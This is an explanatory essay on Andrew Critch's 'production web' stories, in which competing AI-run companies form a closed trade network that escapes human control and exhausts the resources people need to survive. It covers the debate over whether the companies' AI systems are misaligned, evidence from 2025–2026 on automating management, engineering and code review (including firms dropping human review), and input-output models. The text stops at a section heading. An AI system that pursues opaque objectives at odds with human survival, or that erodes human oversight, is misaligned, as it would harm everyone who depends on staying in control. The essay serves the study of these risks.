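# The Production Web and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes: How an Economy of AI-Run Companies Could Fail Humanity

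## What the 2021 production web stories say and the terms they need

The production web is a hypothetical network of automated companies that supply one another with everything they need and can run without human input. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, introduced it in 2021 in a few short stories in which humanity dies out. Critch and Russell (2023) later pointed out in *TASRA*, a paper that sorts large-scale AI risks by who is accountable for them, that most research on extinction from AI had dealt with a single advanced system that goes wrong. The production web stories contain no such system. Companies automate because their rivals automate, and most of the steps look sensible, even generous, to the people who take them. Critch claims that many companies and governments, competing in ordinary ways, could together bring about human extinction without any one of them being the cause.

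In the stories, software firms release AI tools that can do the work of managers or engineers. Companies that adopt the tools outpace those that hold back, so nearly all of them do, and within a few years software and robots have replaced the staff at most of the leading firms. These firms deal with each other faster than any human-run firm can, and companies in materials, real estate, construction and utilities form a closed trade network with factories whose robots can build almost anything. Goods become very cheap. Regulators lose track of how the companies produce so much, and the companies' boards can no longer tell whose interests the companies serve. By the time people agree that something has gone badly wrong, they depend on the companies for their basic needs and cannot shut them down. Production continues, using up or destroying farmland, drinking water and oxygen, which people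 need and machines do not, until humans can no longer survive.

### The post and its variants

Critch, then a research scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, published the stories on 31 March 2021 under the title *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. They appeared on LessWrong, an online forum where many people who work on AI risk post their ideas. Thomas Krendl Gilbert and Ramana Kumar gave comments on the post, and Gilbert also contributed to its main concept. Critch wrote for researchers and institutions already concerned with existential risk from AI, and for AI researchers above all. He therefore tries to change which route to extinction his readers worry about, without first arguing that AI could cause extinction.

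Four months earlier, Critch had published a post that ranked areas of AI research by their usefulness for human survival but contained no concrete extinction scenarios. The stories provide such scenarios, though he gives no forecast of how likely they are. He also declined to propose solutions in the post containing the stories, arguing that bad things can happen whether or not anyone knows how to stop them.

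He places the stories in a two-by-two table. One axis is the speed of the "take-off", the period in which AI goes from useful to world-changing. The other is the number of great powers that AI creates or strengthens. In a unipolar scenario one such power dominates; in a multipolar scenario several coexist. With the stories filled in, the table looks like this:

| | Unipolar | Multipolar |
|---|---|---|
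| **Slow take-off** | not covered | Production Web 1a, 1b and 1c |
| **Fast take-off** | not covered | Production Web 1d and Flash War |

The variants differ as follows:

- **1a, management first:** AI "management assistants" replace managers, and engineering follows.
- **1b, engineering first:** AI coding assistants replace engineers, and management follows.
- **1c, banks adapt:** banks automate themselves to keep up with the companies, where in 1a the companies abandon banks for digital currencies.
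- **1d, DAOs:** decentralized autonomous organizations, whose rules and transactions software carries out, spread through the world economy in about a year.
- **Flash War:** a false alarm in one country's attack-detection system sets off a war that kills everyone, either by automatic retaliation or because human operators follow the alarm.

Critch wrote 1b by visibly editing 1a, striking out some words and adding others in bold, so readers can see that the ending barely changes even though much of the plot does. In 1c, governments try harder, demanding regular reports from the companies and their banks. But some countries relax their rules to attract business, and their economies boom. Stricter countries then loosen their own rules or lose importance, and humanity still dies out. Critch calls a process that keeps reaching the same result, whichever agents carry out its steps, a robust agent-agnostic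 process (RAAP). He asks readers to pay more attention to such processes than to the speed of the technology.

The core of the story predates the post. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) discussed a risk they called the economic displacement of humans. They thought an economy in which machines do most of the trading and consuming would be bleak for many people, but not yet a threat to survival. The threat begins when some combination of autonomous corporations can sustain and expand an economy entirely without humans. People then have nothing to offer that the corporations need, and they lose the influence that trade gives them. Critch and Krueger credit Alan Turing with an argument of this kind as early as 1951. The 2021 stories add a description of how this could happen, covering who automates first, who trades with whom, and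 when the people who might object become unable to do so.

In 2023 Critch retold the story with the computer scientist Stuart Russell. In their summary of its logic, AI spreads at a time when it really does help its users. Control then passes gradually from people to machines under two competitive pressures, one to automate a company's internal work and the other to deal with companies that have already done so. People fail to agree on when, or how far, to slow down. Once the loop of production has closed, neither production nor consumption gives the companies an incentive to protect human well-being. The ending is less settled than in the earlier version. In the best case, people manage a shutdown, but it causes decades of economic dislocation and possibly famine. In the worst case, a military conflict breaks out between people and the companies, or humanity perishes before it can organize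 a defense.

### The terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a comparable loss. Critch and Krueger use what they call the human fragility argument to explain why an economy that merely ignores people could kill them. Human life requires a narrow range of temperatures and air pressures, breathable air, liquid water and complex, digestible food, so most of the states the Earth could end up in would kill us. Machines are less limited and can already work under the ocean, in space and on Mars. A technology that transforms the planet in ways people cannot reverse will therefore probably lead to a state that kills us unless someone makes an effort to prevent it. Critch and Krueger say they cannot tell how much effort would be enough, and the stories depend on there being too little.

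Economists would call the loss of farmland and water in the stories an externality, a cost that a transaction imposes on people who have no part in it. Pollution is the standard case. Critch and Russell give the example of algal blooms, which involve no human producers. The blooms live on sunlight and materials from the sea, and sometimes release toxins that harm other sea life and human swimmers. A closed network of automated companies would be similar. Two companies in the network could both gain from a deal that makes a river undrinkable, and neither would lose a customer it needed.

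A collective action problem arises when a group would do better if its members acted together, but each member has too little reason or power to act alone. In the stories, a company that keeps its human managers loses business to rivals that do not, and a country that regulates strictly loses companies to its neighbors. At the end, humanity has to decide collectively when and how to stop the production web by physical means, while many people depend on it for food.

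Alignment is the term that causes the most trouble. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who became one of the main critics of the stories, defined it narrowly in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018). He calls an AI system aligned with its operator, H, when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". This is intent alignment, and it concerns only motives. Christiano compares such a system to a human assistant who is doing their best. If the assistant buys apples because they believe H likes apples, but H prefers oranges, the assistant has made a mistake but is still aligned. An aligned system can also misjudge the world and miss a bad side effect of an action. Christiano kept to this meaning in an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety, and added that AI could go poorly in other ways.

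Critch used nearly the same definition in his November 2020 post, *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*. He distinguished intent alignment, where a system tries to do what a person or institution wants, from impact alignment, where it succeeds. So the two men largely agree on what "alignment" means, but they disagree over how far alignment in this sense would protect humanity.

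Critch explains his doubts using the notation of Critch and Krueger, which gives the number of human parties first and the number of AI systems second. Single/single means one human party and one AI system, and multi/multi means many of each. A "single" human party can be an institution if its members are united enough for the AI system to treat it as one person. A board of directors with its AI manager is single/single, and the economy in the stories, with its thousands of boards and managers, is multi/multi. Critch and Krueger expect single/single to become multi/multi quickly. Once one party can put a powerful AI system to work, outsiders will want a share of control over it, and its makers will have good commercial reasons to sell copies. Critch wrote that about half of his motivation for the 2020 post was the concern that progress on single/single alignment would not be enough to keep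 humanity safe in the world that follows.

### Whether the companies are misaligned

Critch opens the 2021 post by introducing stories in which "no single source of human or automated agency is the cause" of humanity's death. Christiano and Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, objected in the comments that the cause was obvious. They argued that the AI systems in the stories do not do what the companies' owners want, which is ordinary single/single misalignment. This dispute, which appears in nearly everything written since about the production web, starts from a few lines about the companies' goals.

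Critch writes that each company's objective could be loosely described as "maximizing production" within its industry. But "their true objectives are actually large and opaque networks of parameters", which training had shaped "to yield productive business practices" in the early days of the management software boom. Parameters are the numbers inside a trained AI system that determine its behavior. So nobody in the story has written down the real objective or can determine it by inspecting the system.

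A critic can read this as nearly admitting that the systems are misaligned, since that is true by definition if their true objectives differ from anything the owners would have chosen. Shareholders want returns, but presumably they also want to survive. A little later, Critch himself describes humanity realizing that the companies have pursued "objectives misaligned with preserving our long-term well-being and existence", when their facilities are already too well defended for anyone to stop them.

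The same lines also support Critch's reading. Training gives the systems the productive business practices that business leaders want at the time, and owners and customers do very well for years. No story shows an AI manager refusing an order from its board. Where the word "misaligned" appears, it refers to the survival of humanity rather than the wishes of any one board. On this view, each board could be reasonably content with its own AI manager while the economy as a whole moved toward a result that all the boards would hate.

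Judging only by the wording, the critics seem to have the easier case. The board members die with everyone else, and it is hard to see how a system trying to do what they want could keep working toward that outcome unless it failed to foresee it. But the text can't settle the question, because Critch describes trends and hardly any decisions. He never shows what a particular AI manager knew, or what it told its board, when the water began to run out.

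Later readers disagreed on the same point. One wrote in a review attached to the post that it was among the most important ever written on AI doom scenarios, because it makes clear that a catastrophe does not require an agent to take over the world. He added that he had made every person he mentored on alignment study it. Another replied that "the bulk of the problem IS about agency" and that the post, though well written, draws attention to the wrong problems. The disagreement affects research priorities as well as terminology. Teaching individual AI systems to serve their owners would remove most of the danger in the stories if the critics are right, but if Critch is right, systems that serve their owners fairly well could still compete humanity out of existence, and researchers would also need to work on how companies and countries reach agreements.

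Critch and Russell changed the disputed passage in their 2023 retelling. They describe the companies' objective as an "amorphous combination of profitability, size, market share, and social status", which the systems learned by imitating the decisions of human business leaders. That objective is closer to what executives already pursue, so it is harder to say that the machines have adopted an alien purpose of their own. The retelling still includes the sentence in which humanity discovers that the objectives were misaligned with its survival.

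## How companies hand management and engineering to AI

Story 1a in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* starts with a new algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Several competing technology firms use it to build "management assistants" that analyze a company's cash flows, workflows, messages and relations among staff. At first, the assistants only advise the company on how to make more profitable decisions.

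In the story, managers then find that they can let the software direct their staff and even settle conflicts between colleagues. Nobody orders them to do this. The tools spread through nearly every industry and replace managers at various levels, up to chief executives in some cases. Once enough companies have done this, a firm that is happy with its human managers has little choice but to automate too, because its rivals answer faster, handle more deals at once and negotiate more inventively.

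After the most automated firms begin trading among themselves, one of them automates engineering by developing an "engineer assistant" from the management software. It can write programs, including upgrades to the management assistant, so the companies no longer need people to improve the software that runs them. Software and robots then replace the remaining staff, who leave with very generous retirement packages. These packages remove an obvious source of resistance, since people who retire in comfort have little reason to strike.

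### What changes in the engineering-first story

In story 1b the new algorithm writes code from engineers' plain-language instructions. The two versions compare like this:

| Step | 1a, management first | 1b, engineering first |
|---|---|---|
| First tool | Management assistant | Coding assistant |
| Who automates their own work | Managers, who let the software direct their staff | Engineers, who let the software manage their projects |
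| Most senior job replaced early on | Sometimes the chief executive | Sometimes the chief technology officer |
| What the laggards fail to automate | Decision-making | Software development |
| Where automated negotiation comes from | No separate step | Companies use the coding assistant to build negotiation software |
| Trade network of automated firms | Forms | Forms |
| Second tool, from one company in the network | Engineer assistant | Manager assistant, which decides what to build next and instructs the coding software |
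| Human staff | Replaced within a few years | Replaced within a few years |

In 1b, the coding assistant comes before the management assistant, so engineers are replaced before managers. Critch has to add only one step to the story. Software that already manages a company can plausibly make deals too, but a coding assistant can't, so some companies use it to build negotiation software. Deal-making is therefore automated before the rest of management, and human managers still have their jobs while the trade network forms.

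Critch infers that the outcome does not depend on whether companies automate management or engineering first, as long as they eventually automate both. In both stories, automation rises, human control falls, and humanity eventually dies out. He attributes this to competitive pressure to produce, which rewards any company that replaces human work with something faster. If he is right, forecasters would not need to know which jobs will be automated first to predict that people will be replaced, and anyone who wanted to prevent this could address the competitive pressure.

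The two stories can't establish this by themselves, because Critch made 1b by editing 1a and kept its ending. The comparison does show that both orders are easy to imagine, which helps, because a reader who finds one story far-fetched may find the other ordinary.

The word "eventually" also matters, because if companies automate both kinds of job whatever happens, the order makes no difference to where they finish. But the order could affect whether the second wave comes at all, because it determines who has to agree to it. Managers usually decide what a company automates, and they would probably be keener to start with other people's jobs, as in 1b, than with their own, as in 1a.

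Companies' actions so far fit that expectation. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) mention in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* that Shopify made effective use of AI "a fundamental expectation" of every employee and that Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt the tools. So the first half of 1b serves managers' interests, while the second half goes against them. This conflict could stall 1b at a point that 1a would already have passed. It is not a firm barrier, because owners can overrule their managers and founders can start companies that never hire any.

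### Which route companies are taking

So far, companies have followed something much closer to 1b. The clearest case is Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and also uses them to write its own software. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these figures because it sells Claude, but it says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since the measure counts lines of code and ignores their quality.

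Anthropic's staff still choose the goals. They can give Claude a loosely specified problem and let it choose the method, but Anthropic reports that large gaps remain in Claude's judgment about which goals are worth pursuing. Work is divided in roughly the same way in the first half of 1b, where software does the engineering and people decide what to build. In 1a, the engineer assistant also upgrades the software that manages the companies. This has a partial counterpart at Anthropic, where Claude writes much of the code used to develop the next Claude.

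There are early signs of the second tool in 1b, which decides what to do next. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, and asked its models what they would have done instead. A separate Claude, which could see how each session turned out, judged which next step was better. It preferred the model's choice 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best model of April 2026. This is weak evidence about management in general, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments where the human had chosen poorly, a Claude model did the judging, and choosing the next step in debugging a training run is a much narrower task than running a company.

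Outside the AI companies, progress is slower. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June. Among respondents from organizations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said their organization was scaling up AI agents, which plan and carry out several steps of work on their own, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organizations the figure stayed at 22%. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* breaks the survey's results down by type of work. Information technology comes first, with 12% of respondents reporting agents at scale, followed by knowledge management with 11% and software engineering with 10%. Technical and office work are ahead, as 1b would suggest, though the gaps at the top are small. Manufacturing, which both stories need, is far behind in last place with 3%.

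Evidence that slow adopters fall behind is harder to find. Among respondents, 37% attributed any effect on operating profit to AI, about the same share as the year before, and only about 6% reported a large effect. This could mean that automation doesn't give companies a decisive advantage, but it could also be a result of strong competition. When every firm in an industry buys the same tool, the firms may pass the savings on to customers through lower prices. None of them then earns more than before, but a firm that refused the tool would lose money. We can't tell which explanation is right from what companies say about their own profits.

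Job losses have also come more slowly than people expected. In 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their organization's workforce within a year. In 2026, Tinkoff and colleagues found that only 14% reported such a decline, while two-thirds reported little or no change. The share expecting cuts over the following year still rose to 39%. Those cuts may again come later than respondents expect, but these figures don't show companies replacing whole workforces "within a few years".

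### Whether human managers stay in charge for longer

Engineering-first automation nominally leaves human managers in charge for longer, because companies don't replace them until the second wave. In a sense it also creates more managers, since engineers who used to write code now direct and check software that writes it. How much control these managers keep depends on how well they can check the software's work.

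He and colleagues followed one company through this change. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set the goal of doubling engineering output with AI within twelve months. The officer measured output in merged pull requests, which are code changes that colleagues normally review before they are added. The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared each developer's output before and after that person began to use AI, and accounted for general trends using colleagues whose AI use had not changed.

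The company nearly doubled its output in April 2026, ten months after the announcement. Developers produced about 12% more pull requests when they first adopted the tools, and the gain grew as they kept using them. He and colleagues think AI use caused the increase, but they can't measure the effect precisely because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily.

The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. Within months of the announcement, automated review covered more pull requests than human review did, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Yet the company did not have to undo or repair merged changes more often than before. The automated reviewers may have done the job, but it may also be that some faults had not surfaced yet, or that fewer people were looking closely enough to find them.

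For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and then surveyed 2,590 more. Among those who answered the question, 71% agreed that their code reviews had shifted toward higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Some interviewees welcomed this. If software catches the small mistakes, a person has more time to ask whether a change solves the right problem, which is what a good manager should ask.

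But developers also said that they got tired and that reviews became shallow or were skipped. Reviewers who used AI for review found it no easier to keep up with the volume than those who did not. Some companies have already stopped human review. Newman and colleagues quote the software company StrongDM's instructions to its AI agents, which forbid people to review the code.

Automating engineering first, as in 1b, seems to give people more time, but they may use it badly. They still make the decisions, unlike in 1a, but gradually lose track of what they are deciding about. The management software in 1a is hard to miss because it gives orders to employees and settles their disputes, so unions, courts and newspapers might take an interest long before it took over the chief executive's job. The warning signs in 1b are harder to notice. At the company that He and colleagues studied, they were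 in the review records, while the company's main measure of success showed the extra output but not who had checked it.

This limits Critch's inference but doesn't refute it. If nobody intervenes, the order probably makes little difference to the result. But people can intervene only if they notice the problem while they still have the authority to act on it, and the order affects both when they notice and when they lose that authority.

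### Whether companies really choose the most efficient option

Both stories assume that companies adopt faster ways of working when they appear. The best-known objection came from the reviewer who made everyone he mentored study *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. When another reader asked what he found imperfect in it, he said that Critch assumes a significant part of the economy "always can and does make the most efficient change". In practice, big companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may object to what a company does. He expected that more work on the scenarios could account for most of these factors.

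Slow adoption is the best documented of them. A company that paid for AI tools without limits and encouraged people to experiment took ten months to double its output, and He and colleagues regard its results as an upper bound rather than an average. There were almost no gains in the company's older code. In the McKinsey survey, one respondent in five said running costs limited their organization's use of AI. Nearly three-quarters of respondents in the small high-performing group said their organization had fundamentally redesigned its workflows around AI, compared with only a quarter of the other respondents. Similarly, the computers that companies bought from the 1970s to the 1990s raised productivity only where people also reorganized their work.

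All this makes Critch's "few years" look too short, but slower automation would only delay the outcome he describes. The delay may also be uneven. He and colleagues found larger gains in code that developers had started since 2022, which suggests that young companies without old systems could automate faster. Slow incumbents might then lose their customers to them without ever automating much themselves.

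Companies can also automate too early or too much because their chief executives fear that rivals are pulling ahead. Executives ordered their staff to use AI while the evidence on its benefits was still mixed. Controlled experiments had found that developers finished isolated tasks 21% to 56% faster with AI, but in the largest field study of experienced open-source developers, AI made them 19% slower. The competitive pressure in the stories can therefore arise even if companies misjudge the benefits of AI, as long as enough of their leaders believe they will lose if they wait.

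Customer backlash could do more, at least while the customers are people and can see what they are buying. With software they mostly can't, because a program looks the same to its users whether or not a person reviewed the code. Human customers would have even less influence over firms that sold mainly to other automated firms. Some organizations do still insist on human review. Newman and colleagues note that guidelines from Debian, a volunteer project that maintains an operating system, and OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security, require it for every pull request. Neither has to outsell a rival, which may be part of why they can.

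Protected incumbents are the most serious difficulty for the stories. A company with a monopoly, a license or a government owner can keep its human managers for decades and survive. The trade network needs utilities, and in many countries these are regulated monopolies, so competition may be weakest in an industry that the network can't do without. Large firms are so far scaling up agents at nearly twice the rate of smaller ones, but a large firm can still face fierce competition, so protected firms may not follow the same pattern. However, the network needs only enough automated utilities and builders to supply its members.

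Protection would therefore have to be broad and lasting to keep such a network from forming. Governments could try to provide it by law, for instance by requiring a human to approve certain decisions whatever the cost. Such a requirement might achieve little if the people who sign have no time to read what they are approving, as the reviewers who approved code without a comment suggest.

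## How automated companies come to trade mainly with each other

A company that automates its own work ends up spending much of its time waiting for other companies. Suppose a builder needs ten days to plan a project and another ten to get quotes and signatures from suppliers. If software cuts the planning to one day, the builder still needs eleven days, ten of them spent waiting. Automating the planning further can save at most one day, while switching to suppliers whose software answers within minutes can save almost ten. So companies under pressure to automate eventually come under pressure to deal with other companies that have done the same.

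The trade network in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* grows out of this second pressure. In the management-first story, the companies form a closed economy without anyone planning it, because each one prefers the partners that delay it least. They drop human-run banks for the same reason. Experiments are needed to find out whether real AI agents favor each other as partners.

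Automated companies can trade mainly with each other because they sell what the others need. The robot factories, which Critch calls "precision manufacturing" companies, need the right materials, a place to build, electricity and some 3D printers to start with. The materials, real estate, construction and utility companies can sell them everything except the printers, and the factories can presumably make more of those themselves. In return, the factories can make the drills, cranes, turbines and robots that the other companies need to keep running.

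Critch illustrated the post with a diagram of most of these companies. A diagram in Critch and Russell's 2023 retelling shows the web as a few fully automated industries that supply one another in a closed loop, with no other inputs and no human involvement. They write in the caption that such a web could "completely decouple economic activities from serving human values".

A preference for fast partners explains why automated companies would cluster, but not why the cluster would contain everything it needs. A shipment of steel can take weeks however quickly two programs agree on the price, and a factory can't choose its power company by speed if only one serves the area. For the cluster to supply itself, every essential industry must include some automated companies. In the stories, the pressure to automate internally produces these companies, on the assumption that it works in nearly every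 industry.

### The ascended economy

Critch credits an earlier version of the idea to Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who coined the term "ascended economy". In *Ascended Economy?* (2016), Alexander imagines a company that makes batteries for electric cars. It replaces its inventor, its workers and its chief executive with software and robots, because each replacement raises profits. Then an investment fund run by an algorithm buys the company, which starts selling its batteries for trucks that carry raw materials to other automated companies. The economy still grows, but no person benefits from this part of it.

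Alexander's smallest example has two companies, one that uses mining robots to produce steel and one that uses steel to produce mining robots. If they accept each other's products as payment, they can keep expanding whether or not anyone else wants steel or robots.

Alexander doubted that this would happen on a large scale. He argued that the first companies have to sell to people, the next ones sell to companies that sell to people, and so on, so every company serves human demand directly or indirectly. Nobody has a reason to pay for a closed loop of companies that trade only with each other, so he concluded that one could form only by accident. He also thought superintelligent AI would probably transform the world before anyone could build an economy around it.

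### What the 2023 version changes

Critch and Russell describe how a closed loop could form without anyone paying for it or wanting it. They file their retelling under "diffusion of responsibility", the first of the six types of risk in their taxonomy. It covers harm from AI that so many people and institutions have built that none of them is mainly accountable. They number the story 1b, although it starts with management, like story 1a of 2021. The two compare as follows:

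| | Story 1a (2021) | Retelling (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| What the first tool offers managers | More profitable decisions | The same, plus good publicity and networking opportunities |
| When the engineer assistant appears | After the trade network | Before the trade network |
| Companies that keep their human staff | Fall behind | Fall behind, until almost all companies have automated fully or shut down |
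| Industries in the network | Materials, real estate, construction, utilities, precision manufacturing | The same, plus freight and logistics |
| What the companies pursue | Loosely, "maximizing production" | A mixture of profitability, size, market share and social status |

Adding freight fills a gap, since the 2021 network had nobody to carry goods between companies. The change of objective matters more, because it brings the companies closer to what executives already pursue and gives them goals they can never all satisfy. Market share and status are relative, so one company's gain is another's loss, and the companies would keep competing even when every customer had plenty.

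Critch and Russell summarize the story in four steps: AI proves helpful, people gradually hand over control to it, they fail to agree on a halt, and the economy becomes a closed loop with no incentive to protect people. During the handover, companies come to prefer fully automated partners because such partners close deals faster, a preference missing from Alexander's account. Each company that picks a faster supplier for this reason moves the economy slightly closer to a closed loop, even if its managers are unaware of the effect.

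Companies trading in a closed loop would no longer need people as workers, suppliers or customers, so people would lose the protection that comes from being economically useful. The companies could still have other reasons to look after people, such as laws, instructions from their owners, or AI managers that care what happens to us.

### When a network is self-contained

Economists can give "self-contained" an exact meaning with an input-output model, which records how much of each industry's product other industries use up. For example, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis published *Mapping the U.S. Production Network* in 2018, which divides what a buyer industry pays a supplier industry by the buyer's total output. Construction stands out there for its many strong links to other industries, which fits its place in Critch's list.

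The following example is only an illustration, with invented numbers. An economy has three sectors, and each row gives what one sector uses up to make one unit of its product:

| To make one unit of | Energy | Materials | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Materials | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Machines | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Suppose the sectors produce 20 units of energy, 36 of materials and 44 of machines in one round. Together they use up 10 units of energy, 18.4 of materials and 22.8 of machines, or about half of each. The rest is surplus, which they can use to expand or give to someone else.

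The exact share is λ, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix *A*. When the sectors are in the right proportions, they use up the same share λ of every product, so *xA* = λ*x*, where *x* is the list of outputs. Here λ is about 0.51. If λ is below 1, the network can replace everything it uses and have something left over, but if it is above 1, the network will run down however the companies arrange their trade. If this network reinvests its whole surplus, its output nearly doubles each round, growing by a factor of 1/0.51.

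Now add people. Suppose each unit of output also takes half a unit of human labor, and for each unit of labor the workers consume 0.2 units of each of the three products. Counting that consumption as a cost of production adds 0.1 to every number in the matrix, and the largest eigenvalue rises to 0.82. As machines take over the work, it falls again:

| Labor per unit of output | Largest eigenvalue | Fastest growth per round | If people receive nothing |
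|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 22% | Production stops |
| 0.25 | 0.67 | 50% | Production stops |
| 0 | 0.51 | 96% | Production continues |

As long as production requires some human labor, it depends on feeding workers just as it depends on fueling machines. Once production needs no labor, whatever people consume comes out of the surplus that the network of companies could otherwise use to grow. If people consumed the whole surplus, the network would stay the same size, and if they consumed none, it would grow as fast as it could. Human consumption, once necessary to keep the network running, then only slows its growth. This accounting doesn't predict that the companies will stop supplying people, but it does imply that production would not suffer if they did.

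Most people would lose this protection well before the network stopped needing human labor entirely. A network that still needed a thousand technicians would have to keep them alive, but not the rest of humanity. Many people, such as pensioners, already live on goods they do not work for, relying on savings, relatives and taxes. In the example, everyone ends up in that position, and no human workers are left to support them.

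*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes the hopeful side of the same prospect. Human labor has so far complemented machines, so a country that kept adding machines eventually ran short of people to work with them. If AI and dexterous robots could replace almost all skilled labor, the industrial base could keep doubling many times. The resulting surplus could make everyone rich, but the model doesn't determine who would receive it.

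The table also leaves out natural resources such as ore, land and water. A self-contained network still needs these even though it doesn't need people, which is why the stories can end with the companies using up the farmland.

### Owners and customers

People might still have a claim on the surplus because they own the companies. Alexander thought that humans should always be the "stockholders of last resort", because people have to invest in the first company. Even if that company invests in a second, which invests in a third, the chain of ownership leads back to them. If he is right, people could live on dividends when they are no longer useful as workers.

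A person can own a company on paper without controlling it. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) gives the example of an automated newsletter that collects stories from the internet, distributes them and can find its own customers. The owner profits without further work, and the business would run just as well if she stopped paying attention to it. For now, automated work like this usually stops at some point, for instance when the machine's surroundings change, and someone has to step in. If such a business could run unattended for longer, its owner would need to know less about it.

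Alexander also worried that if a hundred layers of companies separate a mine from any human customer, and each layer wants something slightly different from the one below, the hundredth could want something very different from what people want. His example was a plan to build floating platforms halfway between New York and London so that traders could profit from tiny communication delays, and he wasn't sure whose needs the platforms would serve.

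It is harder for the stories to explain who buys the output. While the web is forming, it sells cheap goods to people, who are presumably a large part of its market. After it closes, its members can still sell to one another, because a company that expands has to buy steel and machines. Such an economy can have plenty of demand without human customers, provided that its companies want to expand. The companies described in 2021 want to expand because they pursue production itself. Those described in 2023 want size and market share, which also leads them to expand. Profit alone might not be enough, because a company that cared only about paying its human shareholders would have little reason to build mines whose output never reached those shareholders.

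Alexander's remaining question was how much money the nonhuman buyers would have, because they could steer the economy only in proportion to their share of it. If people still held most of the money, most companies would still work for them.

### What still takes human labor

Automated companies can supply each other without any human labor only if every essential sector is fully automated. An unstaffed steelworks that buys its robots from a staffed factory still depends on the people in that factory. Progress in the most automated plants is therefore a poor guide to how close the economy is to this point, since that depends on the essential industry that is slowest to automate.

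人民網日本語版's *「ダークファクトリー」を訪ねて* (2026), a report in the Japanese edition of China's state-run People's Daily Online, describes a machining plant at ten at night with hardly anyone in sight. Driverless vehicles carry parts to more than ten large, high-speed machine tools. According to Mein-MMO's *China steht kurz vor der Eröffnung der ersten Fabrik*, a German article from February 2026, analysts at Gartner and Warburg Research expect at least one carmaker to have a fully automated assembly line by the end of the decade. Of 25 leading carmakers, 12 already run pilot projects with advanced robotics. But a "dark factory" of this kind would still need workers. The German metalworkers' union, IG Metall, expects many to move into maintenance, logistics and the supervision of AI.

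Planning and troubleshooting are also mostly human work. Zhang (2026) writes in *Agent Manufacturing* that even highly automated factories rely on engineers and planners to interpret orders, reschedule work and find the causes of faults. AI agents are the first technology that might take over this work, but Zhang cites a survey of such systems in industry in which 75% were at middling stages of technical readiness, past the laboratory but short of routine use. Only 9.1% had evidence from deployment. The management assistants in Critch's story do this work, so factories appear to be well behind offices in automating it.

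Robots also have trouble using their hands. In a 2025 benchmark that Zhang cites, a leading robot control model succeeded at simple grasping tasks about 60% of the time, even after additional training for industrial use. When it had to place objects precisely, it missed by up to 2.2 centimeters. These results may already be out of date, but a robot that performs at this level is far from able to "build almost anything".

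Humanoid robots are supposed to close the gap, because they could use equipment designed for people. Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026), in *When will androids outnumber humans?*, start from an estimate of about 10,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025 and model a scenario with a billion by 2050. In that scenario, human-run industry builds them. They treat robots that build robots separately and derive a threshold much like the eigenvalue test:

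*P* = (*r*/*δ*) × exp(*Ka*)

Here *r* is the basic rate at which each robot contributes new ones, and *δ* is the rate at which robots wear out. The last factor describes how robots become more or less productive as their number, *a*, grows. The robot population can sustain its own growth only if *P* is above 1. If each robot helped build one new robot every five years and lasted ten, *P* would be 2, ignoring the last factor. Zaccone and colleagues could not estimate the real value, because no production data exist for robots that build robots. They also represent all the supply chains with these few rates, so even a *P* above 1 would not show that the mines and power stations could run without people.

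Human-run production of humanoid robots is starting. Owens (2026), in *Tesla begins humanoid production in California*, reported in October that Tesla had begun making its Optimus robot in Fremont and that Elon Musk thought customer shipments could begin in 2027. Most young companies in the field are less advanced. iDNES.cz's *Humanoidní roboti míří do automobilek*, a Czech article from April 2026, describes them as spending hundreds of millions of dollars while still far from a mass market.

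The number of different parts may be the greatest obstacle. The economists Elliott and Golub study products whose makers need many customized inputs, often with only a few possible suppliers for each. An Airbus A380 has millions of parts from more than a thousand companies, many of which depend on specialized suppliers themselves. A production web doesn't need airliners and could use simpler designs than human customers would accept, but it still has to make every part of the machines that make its machines. Critch's precision manufacturers get around this by replacing thousands of specialists with a few factories that can make nearly everything. Nothing in the evidence from 2025 and 2026 comes close to that.

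Every company in the web runs on chips, but Critch's list includes no chipmaker, so the precision manufacturers would have to make them too. Until they could, the web would have to buy its chips from outside, and governments already interfere in that trade. The United States has tightened its export controls on advanced chips several times since October 2022, as Zhang recounts. In August 2025 it let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue.

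## Whether competition squeezes out spending on people

An economy that needs no human labor can still feed people, but doing so slows its growth. Critch expects anyone who accepts slower growth to lose out to competitors who don't. In the comments on his 2021 post, he wrote that entities with no plan for their resources except to "acquire more resources" tend to outcompete entities that also care about something else, such as people having good relationships with their children. Owners who spent money on people would control a shrinking share of the economy, until they could no longer protect anyone.

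Christiano agreed that competition rewards saving and investment, but he thought keeping people safe and comfortable would cost so little that those who paid for it would fall behind competitors extremely slowly.

### How quickly bigger savers pull ahead

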